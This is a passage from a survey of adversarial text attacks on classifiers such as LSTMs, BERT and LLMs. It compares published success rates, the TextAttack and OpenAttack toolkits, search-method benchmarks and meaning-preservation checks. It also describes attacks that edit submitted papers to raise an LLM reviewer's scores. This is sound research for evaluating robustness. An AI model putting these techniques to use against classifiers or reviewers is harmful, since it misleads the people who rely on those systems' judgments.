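| DeepWordBug | Bidirectional LSTM | IMDB | 86.7%, 25.8% | at least 70.2% | 9.3% |
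| TextBugger, white-box | LSTM | IMDB | – | 86.7% | 6.9% |
| Genetic | LSTM | IMDB | – | 97.0% | 14.7% |
| Genetic, run alongside the swarm attack | Bidirectional LSTM | IMDB | – | 86.9% | 9.8% |
| PWWS | LSTM | IMDB | 84.9%, 2.0% | 97.6% | 3.4% |
| Sememes and swarm | Bidirectional LSTM | IMDB | – | 100.0% | 3.7% |
| TextFooler | LSTM | IMDB | 89.8%, 0.3% | 99.7% | 5.1% |
| BERT-Attack | LSTM | IMDB | 89.8%, 10.2% | 88.6% | 2.7% |
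| Hard-label genetic | LSTM | IMDB | – | 99.8% | 2.9% |
| Genetic, run alongside the swarm attack | BERT | IMDB | – | 87.5% | 7.4% |
| Genetic, run alongside BERT-Attack | BERT | IMDB | unknown, 45.7% | about 50% | 4.9% |
| Sememes and swarm | BERT | IMDB | – | 98.7% | 3.7% |
| TextFooler | BERT | IMDB | 90.9%, 13.6% | 85.0% | 6.1% |
| BAE, replace and insert | BERT | IMDB | 85.0%, 16.0% | 81.2% | – |
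| BERT-Attack | BERT | IMDB | 90.9%, 11.4% | 87.5% | 4.4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT-Large | IMDB | 98.2%, 12.4% | 87.4% | 2.9% |
| Hard-label genetic | BERT | IMDB | – | 98.9% | 3.1% |
| HotFlip | Character-level CNN and LSTM | AG's News | – | 98.2% | – |
| Kuleshov and colleagues' greedy attack | LSTM | Yelp | 95.3%, 24.0% | 74.8% | – |
| CLARE | BERT | AG's News | – | 79.1% | 6.1% |

### Why the table cannot rank the attacks

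The same attack can get very different results in different papers. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of IMDB reviews against BERT in its developers' test, but the accuracies Garg and Ramakrishnan report in the BAE paper imply a success rate of 62.4%. The genetic attack has two success rates against BERT, 87.5% and about 50%.

The lower of those two figures is the least certain in the table. Li, Ma and colleagues ran the genetic attack on only 50 IMDB reviews and left BERT's original accuracy blank, so the conversion to a success rate uses the 90.9% from their other tests. With so few reviews, chance could move the result by about 14 percentage points either way. The reported accuracy of 45.7% also can't be a share of 50 reviews, which would be a whole multiple of 2%. It could be 21 out of 46 if they counted only the reviews that BERT had classified correctly, and the success rate would then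 be 54.3%.

The LSTMs also differed between papers. Gao and colleagues used one with 100 hidden units and randomly initialized word vectors. Alzantot and colleagues attacked one with 128 units that averaged its outputs over the whole review. TextFooler's target was a bidirectional LSTM with 150 units and pre-trained GloVe vectors.

Differences in text length and editing limits also make the attacks hard to compare. Measured as a percentage of words, the genetic attack seems to need nearly three times as much editing as TextFooler, but it was tested on shorter reviews, so it changed only about a third more words (15 against 11). Unlike TextFooler, it also had a limit on the share of words it could change.

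Jin and colleagues seem not to have compared TextFooler with earlier attacks on the same target model and dataset, although they say they did. They report that the genetic attack had a 97.0% success rate on IMDB, with 14.7% of the words changed, and 70.0% on SNLI, with 23.0% changed. All four numbers match those in the genetic attack's own paper, by Alzantot and colleagues. The caption names InferSent, which encodes each sentence with an LSTM, as the target for SNLI, but Alzantot and colleagues attacked a simpler network that adds up the word vectors in each sentence.

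The figures for TextBugger in the comparison with TextFooler, 86.7% and 6.9%, equal the white-box results in *TextBugger*. The comparison is therefore between TextFooler's black-box attack on one LSTM and TextBugger's gradient-based attack on another. TextFooler's lead of 13 percentage points probably does not come entirely from the difference in models, but how much of it does cannot be determined from this comparison.

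BERT-Attack's comparison with TextFooler is more reliable. Li, Ma and colleagues report the same starting accuracy for BERT on IMDB, 90.9%, and say they used the same 1,000 test reviews. But BERT-Attack's lead is only 22 reviews out of 1,000.

### LSTM and BERT under the same attack

Comparisons within a single paper avoid most of these problems, because the attack, the test texts and the rules for counting stay the same. "Is BERT Really Robust?", which introduced TextFooler, has the most complete set. The table gives success rates calculated from the paper's accuracies, along with the share of words changed and the number of queries.

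| Dataset | LSTM: success | Words | Queries | BERT: success | Words | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 96.2% | 14.9% | 126 | 86.6% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB | 99.7% | 5.1% | 666 | 85.0% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.8% | 10.6% | 629 | 93.2% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG's News | 95.8% | 18.6% | 273 | 86.7% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 82.6% | 10.1% | 3,343 | 80.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT was harder to attack than the LSTM on all five datasets. Against BERT, TextFooler had to change between 12% and 31% more words, and it made about 30% more queries on four datasets and 70% more on IMDB. Its success rates differed most on IMDB, where BERT still correctly classified about one in seven of the texts it had classified correctly before the attack, compared with about one in 300 for the LSTM.

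The fake news articles were difficult to attack whichever model classified them. The LSTM, the CNN and BERT all kept between 15.9% and 19.3% accuracy under attack, because Jin and colleagues could easily make a classifier label a genuine article as fake but found it much harder to make one label a fake article as genuine.

Jin and colleagues also conclude that models with higher original accuracy are generally harder to attack. This holds for BERT, but not always for the CNN and LSTM. On the AG's News and fake news datasets, the CNN was more accurate than the LSTM before the attack and less accurate after it. BERT's pre-training may therefore matter more than its original accuracy, perhaps because it exposed the model to uncommon synonyms in many contexts.

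BERT's advantage disappeared on the short sentence pairs in SNLI. TextFooler succeeded on 95.5% of pairs against BERT, compared with 95.8% against InferSent and 94.1% against ESIM, both LSTM-based models. For all three, it changed about 18% of the words and made about 60 queries per pair. The sentences are so short that swapping a single word may remove most of the evidence any model could use.

BERT's advantage also shrinks when an attack has more replacements to choose from. On IMDB reviews, the swarm attack succeeded 98.7% of the time against BERT and 100.0% against the bidirectional LSTM. The hard-label genetic attack succeeded 98.9% of the time against BERT and 99.8% against the LSTM. The gap was larger for GAversary, the genetic attack from 2026, whose results on MR convert to success rates of 76.8% against BERT and 91.0% against an LSTM.

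BERT-Attack's result on IMDB is an exception. It reduced the LSTM's accuracy to 10.2%, compared with 0.3% for TextFooler, and its success rates against the LSTM and BERT were almost equal. Both papers report the same original accuracy for the LSTM, so they may well have attacked the same model. The most likely explanation is that BERT-Attack only considers a set percentage of the most important words, while TextFooler can work through the whole review. BERT-Attack changed about six words per review, compared with about 11 for TextFooler.

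Words that BERT proposed could still fool the LSTM. On Yelp, BERT-Attack lowered the LSTM's accuracy from 96.0% to 1.1%, slightly further than TextFooler did, while changing fewer than half as many words. That is a success rate of 98.9%, compared with 94.7% against BERT.

Using a larger BERT did not help much against attacks. BERT-Attack succeeded on 87.4% of IMDB reviews against BERT-Large and 87.5% against the standard version, although BERT-Large was much more accurate before the attack. On Yelp, BERT-Large did a little better, but the attack still succeeded 91.6% of the time.

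On MultiNLI, Li, Ma and colleagues had to change 21.7% of the words to fool ESIM, but only 7.4% to fool BERT-Large. They suspect ESIM is more robust because it encodes the two sentences separately. TextFooler changed about as many words for ESIM as for BERT on this dataset, so ESIM's advantage may depend on the attack.

### Whether one model's adversarial examples fool another

The papers differ on how often adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. The table shows how often a model misclassified IMDB reviews that had been altered to fool a different model, and how often it misclassified unaltered reviews.

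| Attack | Made for | Tested on | Misclassified | Usual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM | 62.5% | 13.3% |
| DeepWordBug | Bidirectional LSTM | LSTM | 61.8% | 13.7% |
| TextBugger | LSTM | CNN | 23.8% | 10.6% |
| TextFooler | LSTM | CNN | 25.1% | 10.8% |
| TextFooler | LSTM | BERT | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| TextFooler | BERT | LSTM | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| BERT-Attack | LSTM | BERT | 17% | 9.1% |
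| BERT-Attack | BERT | LSTM | 22% | 10.2% |

DeepWordBug's misspellings transferred best between models. Reviews made for the bidirectional LSTM lowered the ordinary LSTM's accuracy to 38.2%, slightly further than a direct attack did (41.6%). Reviews made for the ordinary LSTM lowered the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy only to 37.5%, while a direct attack lowered it to 25.8%. Two other LSTMs with pre-trained word vectors resisted better, but their accuracy on reviews made for the first two models was still only 49.6% to 60.7%.

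One reason for the difference is that a typo makes a word unrecognizable to almost any word-level model, and different sentiment classifiers probably depend on many of the same words. TextFooler and BERT-Attack choose a synonym because one particular model handles it badly, but another model may handle the same synonym correctly.

The attacks also stop at different points. DeepWordBug changes all 20 words even if the first typo was enough, so it often alters the text more than necessary to fool the original model. TextFooler and BERT-Attack stop once the prediction changes, which may leave the text only just past that model's decision threshold. A second model with a slightly different threshold could then classify it correctly.

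Gao and colleagues tested the transfer of attacks only between LSTMs, whereas TextFooler's developers tested it between different architectures. BERT misclassified just 9.8% of the reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool the CNN, compared with 9.1% of unaltered reviews. The true effect may be slightly larger, since the CNN had classified all of those reviews correctly before the attack, so they may have been easier than average.

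Transfer was much stronger for sentence pairs. The second model misclassified between 32% and 51% of TextFooler's SNLI pairs, and between 40% and 57% of BERT-Attack's MultiNLI pairs. Some of these may not be errors, because an edit that changes the relation between two sentences should change every good model's answer.

TextBugger's highest transfer rate was 54.3%, for comments altered to fool a logistic regression model and then tested on ParallelDots' toxicity detector. This rate also calls for caution, because the detector was only 72.4% accurate on ordinary comments.

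Only one of four comparisons in Jin and colleagues' results supports their claim that examples made for BERT, their most accurate model, transfer best. On IMDB, for example, the CNN misclassified 25.1% of the reviews made for the LSTM but 15.9% of those made for BERT. An attacker targeting an unknown classifier would therefore not necessarily do better by creating examples for the most accurate model available.

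### The same attacks on large language models

A large language model can act as a classifier when asked to choose from a list of answers. Three 2025 studies tested the older attacks on newer models, none more recent than early 2025.

*Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (Dubrovsky, Gubina et al., 2025) tested attacks on Qwen2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, open models with seven to eight billion parameters. It used 285 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 academic and professional subjects. The models had to answer A, B, C or D, so the task amounts to four-class classification. The attacks could alter the question and the instructions but not the answer options, and they used the probabilities the model gave the four letters.

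The researchers wanted edits that would reduce one model's accuracy without affecting the others. They screened 17 ready-made attacks and chose BAE and DeepWordBug as the most promising. Both moderately reduced accuracy, but they affected all the models similarly. The average difference between the targeted model and the other two rarely exceeded five percentage points, or about 14 questions.

DeepWordBug generally did less damage than BAE. Dubrovsky and colleagues think that modern language models handle typos well because of how they split words into pieces. This would remove the main weakness that DeepWordBug exploited in word-level LSTMs. They also point out that word replacements can subtly alter a question's meaning, so part of BAE's effect may come from these changes in meaning.

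Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, tested language models that review scientific papers. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small-3.1, and attacked them with DeepWordBug, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, among others. A full paper is too long for these attacks to search, so the researchers first narrowed down where to edit:

1. Give the model the unaltered paper and ask for a review.
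2. Find the passages in the paper whose wording the review repeats.
3. Run the attack on those passages only, and keep the version that raises the paper's total score most.

The total is the sum of the model's scores for eight aspects, such as originality, clarity and soundness. The test papers were submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, including 427 from 2017 and 523 from 2020 to 2023. Lin and colleagues conclude that simple changes to the text can easily distort the models' assessments.

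Their threshold for success is low, however. An attack counts as successful if it raises the total by one point, for example by moving clarity from 6 to 7 and changing nothing else. The search also keeps the highest-scoring of many versions, so if a model's scores vary slightly between runs, that version will tend to beat the original even when the edits have no effect. The success rate is therefore hard to compare with those for LSTMs and BERT, where an attack had to change the predicted class.

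*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) reports the most striking contrast between models, but on the weakest evidence. TextFooler fooled BERT on 45 of the 48 texts (93.75%) that BERT had classified correctly, changing 21.9% of the words. BERT-Attack never fooled RoBERTa, and TextFooler never fooled Flan-T5, a Google model that follows written instructions.

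The RoBERTa result is based on only seven attacks, because the model had classified only seven of 20 texts correctly. An attack that normally succeeds a third of the time would fail seven times in a row in about one test out of 17. Gidatkar and colleagues give RoBERTa's original accuracy as 35% in one place and 20% in another. BERT's was 48% on a sentiment task with two classes, slightly worse than guessing, so the models may not have been working properly before the attacks began.

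## What did shared toolkits and search benchmarks reveal?

Shared toolkits let researchers run many attacks on the same models under the same rules. In the first benchmark built on one of these toolkits, an attack's success depended more on its search space (the set of altered texts available to it) than on its search method (the procedure for selecting among them).

### Two changes at once

Before 2020, researchers usually released each attack with its own code and tested it on their own models. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) explain in *TextAttack* that reimplementing an earlier attack was slow and error-prone because papers left out small details that affected the results.

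Even when two attacks ran on the same model, it was hard to tell why one did better. A new attack typically combined a new search method with a new list of replacements or new constraints, so a higher success rate might have come from a better search or from having more texts to choose from.

Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give TextFooler as an example of comparing attacks that have different constraints. TextFooler was compared with the genetic attack, but it filtered its texts with a sentence encoder, while the genetic attack used a language model. In a worse case, another team claimed to have a better search method than the genetic attack's, but their own attack had no constraints to preserve meaning. The PWWS and swarm attack papers did compare search methods within one search space, though they tested only a few.

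### TextAttack's four parts

TextAttack, which Morris and colleagues released in May 2020, is a Python library that builds every attack from four parts:

- The goal function decides whether the model's output counts as a success, for example any wrong class.
- The transformation produces candidate texts, for example by swapping in near-synonyms.
- The constraints reject candidates that differ too much from the original.
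- The search method decides which candidates to try and which to keep.

The transformation and the constraints together define the search space. By October 2020, TextAttack included 16 ready-made attacks, called recipes, and 82 trained models. The table shows the recipes for four attacks. All four also leave stop words alone and change each word at most once.

| | TextFooler | Genetic attack | DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack |
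|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong class | Any wrong class | Any wrong class, or a chosen one | Any wrong class |
| Transformation | 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Insert, delete, swap or substitute a letter | 48 candidates from BERT |
| Constraints | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | At most 20% of words changed, word distance, language model | Edit distance of at most 30 | At most 40% of words changed, sentence similarity of at least 0.2 |
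| Search | Greedy, words ranked by deletion | Genetic, 60 texts, 20 generations | Greedy, words ranked by importance | Greedy, words ranked by unknown token |

TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack use nearly the same search method and differ mainly in their search spaces. TextFooler and the genetic attack draw replacements from the same embeddings but search differently.

Fitting the attacks into a common form also changed some of them. The original genetic attack targeted a specific wrong class and could replace a word more than once. The original DeepWordBug introduced typos without checking their effect. TextAttack's version uses a greedy search that queries the model with each candidate, keeps the best and stops when the prediction changes.

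### Putting parts together in new ways

Because the parts of an attack are separate, a researcher can keep TextFooler's source of replacements and swap its greedy search for a beam search. Morris and colleagues give a command that runs nearly this attack on an LSTM trained on MR. The attack replaces words with counter-fitted neighbours that have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 and the same part of speech, changes at most two words, and keeps the four best texts at each step.

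To see what the beam search adds, suppose the model gives "a clever, moving drama" a positive score of 0.90 and the attack may change two words.

| Swaps | Positive score |
|---|---|
| clever → shrewd | 0.70 |
| moving → touching | 0.75 |
| drama → theatre | 0.85 |
| shrewd and touching | 0.60 |
| shrewd and theatre | 0.62 |
| touching and theatre | 0.45 |

TextFooler's search changes one word at a time and keeps each change. If it starts with "clever", it keeps "shrewd", and no second swap brings the score below 0.60, so the attack fails. A beam search of width four keeps all three single swaps, so it also tries "touching" together with "theatre", which changes the prediction. Both methods choose from the same texts, so the difference must come from the search.

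Researchers can replace the other parts just as easily. A new goal function would let TextFooler attack a translation program. *TextAttack* (Morris, Yoo and Qi, 2020), a later paper on the library's design, shows how to run PWWS on a French model by switching to a French version of WordNet.

Two attacks on BERT mostly repeated their own earlier queries when tested on 100 SST-2 sentences. The genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per sentence, of which 736 were repeats, and the swarm attack made 3,745, of which 3,080 were repeats. TextAttack stores the model's answers, so a repeated query takes almost no computation. Published query counts may therefore depend on whether the code stores answers as well as on the attack itself.

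### Published results and reruns

In an appendix, Morris and colleagues compare published results with their own reruns in TextAttack. The table shows some of the success rates, with perturbation rates in brackets where available.

| Attack | Model and dataset | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | LSTM, MR | 96.2% (14.9%) | 97.4% (13.6%) |
| TextFooler | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% (6.1%) | 100.0% (7.2%) |
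| TextFooler | BERT, AG's News | 86.7% (22.0%) | 79.5% (23.5%) |
| TextFooler | BERT, SNLI | 95.5% (18.5%) | 96.3% (7.2%) |
| Genetic | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% (14.7%) | 73.0% (4.0%) |
| Swarm | BERT, SST-2 | 91.2% (8.2%) | 91.3% (12.9%) |
| Swarm | BERT, SNLI | 78.9% (11.7%) | 91.8% (6.2%) |
| BAE | BERT, MR | 48.3% | 61.5% |
| DeepWordBug | LSTM, AG's News | 72.5% | 83.4% (19.4%) |

The full appendix has 18 such pairs. The two success rates are within five percentage points in ten pairs, and the rerun has the higher rate in 14. The original claims that these models were easy to fool therefore held up well, although the exact figures often did not. The comparison does not include BERT-Attack.

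Morris and colleagues explain several of the differences. They reran Jia and colleagues' faster genetic attack, which has stricter constraints. Their swarm attack combined three synonym lists, so it had more replacements to choose from. Their LSTMs used ordinary GloVe vectors. BAE's developers had used counter-fitted vectors, which probably made their models more robust to synonym swaps.

TextFooler's success rate on IMDB rose from 85% to 100% in the rerun. The rerun used only 100 reviews, but if the true rate were 85%, the chance of no failures would be less than one in a million. A difference between the models or the attack settings is a more likely explanation. On SNLI, TextAttack joins the two sentences into one text, so it probably counts the words of both when it calculates the perturbation rate, although the attack changes only the second. This would explain the low perturbation rates.

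### OpenAttack

Zeng, Qi and colleagues introduced a second toolkit, *OpenAttack*, in September 2020. They argue that TextAttack's four-part structure is too rigid for attacks that rewrite whole sentences. OpenAttack lets developers write an attack's main procedure however they like and gives them shared tools for processing text, finding replacements, querying the model and measuring results.

OpenAttack includes 15 attacks, three of which rewrite sentences, a type TextAttack did not have. The attacks cover every level of access to the model, from those that need gradients to VIPER, which swaps characters for look-alikes without using the model.

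OpenAttack supports English and Chinese. Zeng and colleagues describe TextAttack as English-only, but *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) lists both languages for both toolkits. The system it describes is for building tests in Tibetan, because existing toolkits serve languages with far more data.

Zeng and colleagues also present parallel processing as an advantage. Using two processes instead of one cut the average time for a swarm attack on a sentence from 102 seconds to 52. But TextAttack could already run attacks on several graphics processors at once by October 2020.

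Both teams attacked BERT on SST-2 with several of the same attacks:

| Attack | TextAttack | OpenAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.8% | 90% |
| Swarm | 91.3% | 82% |
| BAE | 66.6% | 77% |
| Genetic | 46.5% | 36% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.3% | 46% |

The teams used different copies of BERT, and Zeng and colleagues allowed at most 500 queries per sentence, which puts the swarm and genetic attacks at a disadvantage. The limit can't explain DeepWordBug's result, because that attack averaged only 22 queries. That is about one per word in a typical film-review sentence, which suggests that OpenAttack's version, like the original, makes its typos without testing them. TextAttack's version tests them and succeeds far more often.

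Zeng and colleagues say they confirmed that their implementations were correct by comparing their results with the published ones. But at least one of their figures looks wrong. They report that BAE changed 68% of the words, which in a 20-word sentence would be about 14 words and require at least 14 edits, yet the average edit distance was only 5.4. BAE can insert words, and each insertion shifts the later words by one place, so the software may have counted all of those as changed.

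### Testing search methods in the same search space

Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack to test the search methods separately from the rest of the attacks. They compared:

- greedy search, which tries every permitted swap at each step and keeps the best
- beam search with a width of four or eight
- greedy search with importance ranking, which settles the order of the words first
- the genetic search from Alzantot and colleagues
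- the particle swarm search

They ranked words in five ways: by deleting each word, replacing it with the unknown token, calculating its PWWS score, measuring its gradient, or shuffling the words at random. They ran every search in three search spaces:

| Source of replacements | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings | Word similarity, BERTScore, part of speech |
| HowNet sememes | BERTScore, part of speech |
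| WordNet synonyms | Sentence similarity score, part of speech |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are by comparing the vectors that BERT produces for their words. The researchers set every similarity threshold to 0.9. They attacked BERT on Yelp, MR and SNLI, and an LSTM on Yelp and MR, using 500 texts from MR and 1,000 each from Yelp and SNLI. They tested each of these five combinations of model and dataset with three search spaces, for a total of 15 tests.

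The table shows results for BERT on Yelp reviews with no query limit. The figures in brackets are the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Search method | Embeddings | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
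| Ranked by PWWS score | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

If a researcher had introduced swarm search and sememe replacements together and compared them with an attack that ranks words by deletion and takes replacements from embeddings, the success rate would have risen from 33.7% to 96.6%, or by 63 percentage points. Sememe replacements with deletion ranking would already have reached 91.9%, so swarm search would have added only about five points. With embedding replacements, swarm search would have added about 14 points.

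The search space also explains why many of these rates are well below the published ones. TextFooler's developers reported a 93.2% success rate against BERT on Yelp. The same kind of search over the same embeddings succeeded on only 33.7% of reviews when each replacement had to pass the stricter similarity tests.

BERT was again harder to fool than the LSTM. On MR with embedding replacements, the wider beam search fooled BERT on 21.8% of texts and the LSTM on 38.6%. On Yelp with sememe replacements, the rates were 95.6% and 98.6%, so a large enough search space nearly removed BERT's advantage.

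### Why some searches need so many queries

Importance ranking needs few queries because it processes each word only once or twice. If a text has W words and each has T permitted replacements, the search makes W queries to rank the words and at most W × T to test the replacements, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Before each swap, plain greedy search tests the replacements for every unchanged word, which takes up to W × T queries for a text of W words with T possible replacements each. Longer texts usually also need more swaps, so the total number of queries grows roughly with W². A beam search of width b runs these tests on up to b candidate texts at each step.

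The table compares a 100-word text that needs ten swaps with a 200-word text that needs 20, assuming ten permitted replacements per word. The figures for the genetic and swarm searches are rough upper limits for 60 texts and 20 rounds, based on Yoo and colleagues' formulas.

| Search method | Queries grow with | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking | W × T | 200 | 400 |
| Greedy | W² × T | 9,550 | 38,100 |
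| Beam, width 8 | 8 × W² × T | 69,400 | 290,800 |
| Genetic | 60 × 20 × T | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Swarm | 60 × 20 × W × T | 1,200,000 | 2,400,000 |

For a 100-word text with ten possible substitutes per word, importance ranking takes 100 queries to rank the words and another 100 to test substitutes for the top ten. Greedy search makes 1,000 queries before its first swap, 990 before its second, and so on.

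Real attacks need fewer queries because many words have no permitted replacement. On the short SNLI pairs, importance ranking sometimes took more queries than greedy search. With embedding replacements, greedy search took seven queries per successful attack and ranking by deletion took 22, because ranking the words took more queries than trying every replacement.

### Which search method to choose

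Yoo and colleagues say that the wider beam search and the swarm search had the highest success rates for every model and dataset, but in their own results for SNLI with WordNet synonyms, the genetic search and the narrower beam search both slightly outperformed the swarm search. The swarm search succeeded only 1.2 percentage points more often than the wider beam search on average, but it made 6.3 times as many queries, even after the researchers left out one extreme case.

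The genetic search did worse than its reputation suggested, making more queries than the wider beam search in 11 of the 15 tests and achieving a higher success rate in only one. Alzantot and colleagues had found that it easily beat a greedy baseline that changed randomly chosen words. Greedy search that considers every position is much stronger, and its success rate averaged only about two percentage points below that of the wider beam search.

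PWWS was also a poor compromise. Its average success rate was about 1.5 points below that of plain greedy search, and it made more queries in eight of the 15 tests. It must test every replacement once to rank the words, which takes many queries for short texts.

Ranking words by deleting them or replacing them with the unknown token worked at least as well as ranking by gradient in 12 of the 15 tests, so a black-box attacker loses little at this step by not having gradients. The ranking mattered most in the HowNet search space, where a random order lowered the success rate on Yelp from 91.9% to 72.3%. Each unhelpful swap makes the text less similar to the original, so an attack that starts with unimportant words may reach the similarity limit before it changes the prediction.

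Yoo and colleagues also limited queries per text to 20,000 on Yelp and 3,000 on the other datasets. On Yelp and MR, importance ranking did best when the query limit was low, and greedy and beam search overtook it as the limit rose. At the lowest limits, random order did better than ranking by deletion, which uses its first queries to rank the words.

Beam search also changed the fewest words. Among Yelp reviews on which every method fooled BERT using sememe-based substitutions, the wider beam changed 2.4% of the words, compared with 5.1% for ranking by deletion and 6.1% for the swarm search.

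The researchers recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and importance ranking for longer texts or when time is short. For long texts where the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or swarm search.

### Too few replacements to search

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, questioned whether this was a good test of search methods. With a minimum similarity of 0.9, a word in the counter-fitted embeddings has only 0.72 permitted replacements on average, even before the other constraints apply. Most words therefore have at most one replacement, which leaves little room for a sophisticated search to help.

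The random method picked both the words and their replacements at random and kept any swap that helped. On the MR movie-review dataset, it fooled BERT on 17.3% of texts with about 15 queries each, while greedy search fooled it on 20.6% with 35. Without any constraints, the random method succeeded on 98.7% of texts with 16 queries each, while greedy search succeeded on all of them but needed 1,112 queries.

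Berger and colleagues conclude that neither the constrained nor the unconstrained task separates good search methods from bad ones, because the constraints are too strict and the unconstrained task is too easy. Their conclusion is convincing for the embedding search space, the only one they tested. In the HowNet space, changing words in a random order fooled BERT on 48.8% of MR texts, compared with 81.2% for the wider beam search, so the choice of search method clearly mattered there.

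Without constraints, the random method changed 37.5% of the words, four times as many as greedy search, and it could replace the same word repeatedly. A careful search may still be worth the extra queries if it leaves more of the original text intact.

### TCAB collects 1.5 million attacks

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) used both toolkits to create the Text Classification Attack Benchmark, a collection of 1,504,607 successful adversarial examples. The examples came from 12 attacks on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet, using three datasets for sentiment and three for abusive comments.

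Asthana and colleagues wanted to help defenders work out which attack had produced a text, assuming that many attackers will use whatever software is easiest to get. Their detectors distinguished altered from unaltered texts with an average accuracy of 91.7%. The detectors identified the right attack, or correctly detected none, 66.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. However, the researchers trained and tested them on the same set of attacks, so these results do not show how well the detectors would identify an attack with different settings.

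TCAB also shows how much a query limit can change results. It allowed each attack at most 500 queries per text. On IMDB, the swarm attack succeeded on 27% of reviews and TextFooler on 51%, whereas their developers had reported 98.7% and 85.0% against BERT. The swarm attack's developers had used shorter reviews, and TextFooler's developers had allowed it more than twice as many queries on average.

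Two versions of the same attack could also perform differently. OpenAttack's version of TextBugger succeeded on 79% of IMDB reviews, while TextAttack's succeeded on 57%. On SST-2, TextAttack's version did slightly better, at 68% to 65%.

In TCAB, an attack is successful if it changed the model's prediction, even if it also changed the correct label. In one example, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the model reasonably switched from negative to positive. When crowdworkers rated a sample of 5,581 altered texts, the original label still applied to about 51% of the sentiment texts and 81% of the abusive ones.

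### The risk of default recipes

Researchers still often choose their attacks from ready-made collections. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes a competition entry that combined attacks from TextAttack and OpenAttack. Its developers chose the attacks based on earlier papers and their own preliminary test. Dubrovsky and colleagues also used ready-made attacks in their 2025 tests on large language models.

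Shared toolkits save time and make results easier to reproduce, but a toolkit's recipe for an attack may not match the published version. TextAttack's 2020 recipe for BAE can replace words but not insert them, and replacement alone was the weakest version of the attack in BAE's original experiments. A model that resists the recipe may therefore still be vulnerable to the full attack.

Other recipes are more permissive than the original attacks. The BERT-Attack recipe has no antonym filter, although the original used one for sentiment tasks, and the recipe's minimum sentence similarity of 0.2 is low enough to allow large changes in meaning. The swarm recipe omits the 25% limit on changed words that the attack's developers used in their tests. A model may look weaker against these recipes than it would against the published attacks.

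Defenders who prepare only for the replacements in a standard recipe face a related problem. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* that defenders usually don't know which replacements a real attacker will use. For example, a defence built around the 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours could do well against TextFooler but fail against an attack that uses BERT to propose replacements.

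## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

When an attack changes a text's correct label, the model should change its prediction, but the attack success rate still counts this as an error. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that praises "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". TextFooler changed "powerful" to "pompous" and "intrigue" to "plots", and BERT's prediction went from positive to negative. Many readers would also consider the altered review negative.

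### The attack developers' own checks

Most developers asked a few people to label altered texts. The table shows four of these checks, with participant numbers from *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023).

| Attack | Participants | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 3 | Texts with character changes | Median accuracy 1.78 percentage points lower than on originals |
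| Genetic | 20 | 100 film reviews | 92.3% of answers matched the original label |
| TextFooler | 2 | 100 MR reviews and 100 SNLI pairs | Labels matched on 92% and 85% |
| BERT-Attack | 3 | IMDB reviews and MultiNLI pairs | Accuracy fell from 91% to 85% and from 90% to 70% |

People also mislabel ordinary texts, so their accuracy on altered texts means little without their accuracy on the originals. The 92.3% accuracy reported for the genetic attack lacks this baseline. BERT-Attack measured both, and its result on MultiNLI is the worst of the four, with people giving the wrong answer three times as often after the attack changed the second sentence.

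Two of the teams also asked whether the altered texts were similar to the originals. Alzantot and colleagues used a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different) and got an average of 2.23. This is about two fifths of the way to "very different", though they describe the difference as small. Jin and colleagues scored each pair 1 for "similar", 0.5 for "ambiguous" and 0 for "dissimilar", and TextFooler's altered texts averaged 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. Their two judges, both native English speakers, also rated the grammar of the altered texts only slightly lower than that of the originals (4.01 against 4.22 out of 5 on MR).

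### Four kinds of constraint

Morris and several other TextAttack researchers thought the field had no shared definition of a successful attack. Their 2020 paper sorts the constraints on an altered text into four kinds and illustrates them with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Semantics:** the text must keep its meaning, which rules out "a winter's day".
- **Grammaticality:** the edits must not add grammatical errors, which rules out "Shall I compares thee".
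- **Overlap:** the text must share most of its characters with the original, which rules out a version full of typos.
- **Non-suspicion:** the text must look unaltered, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee", because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

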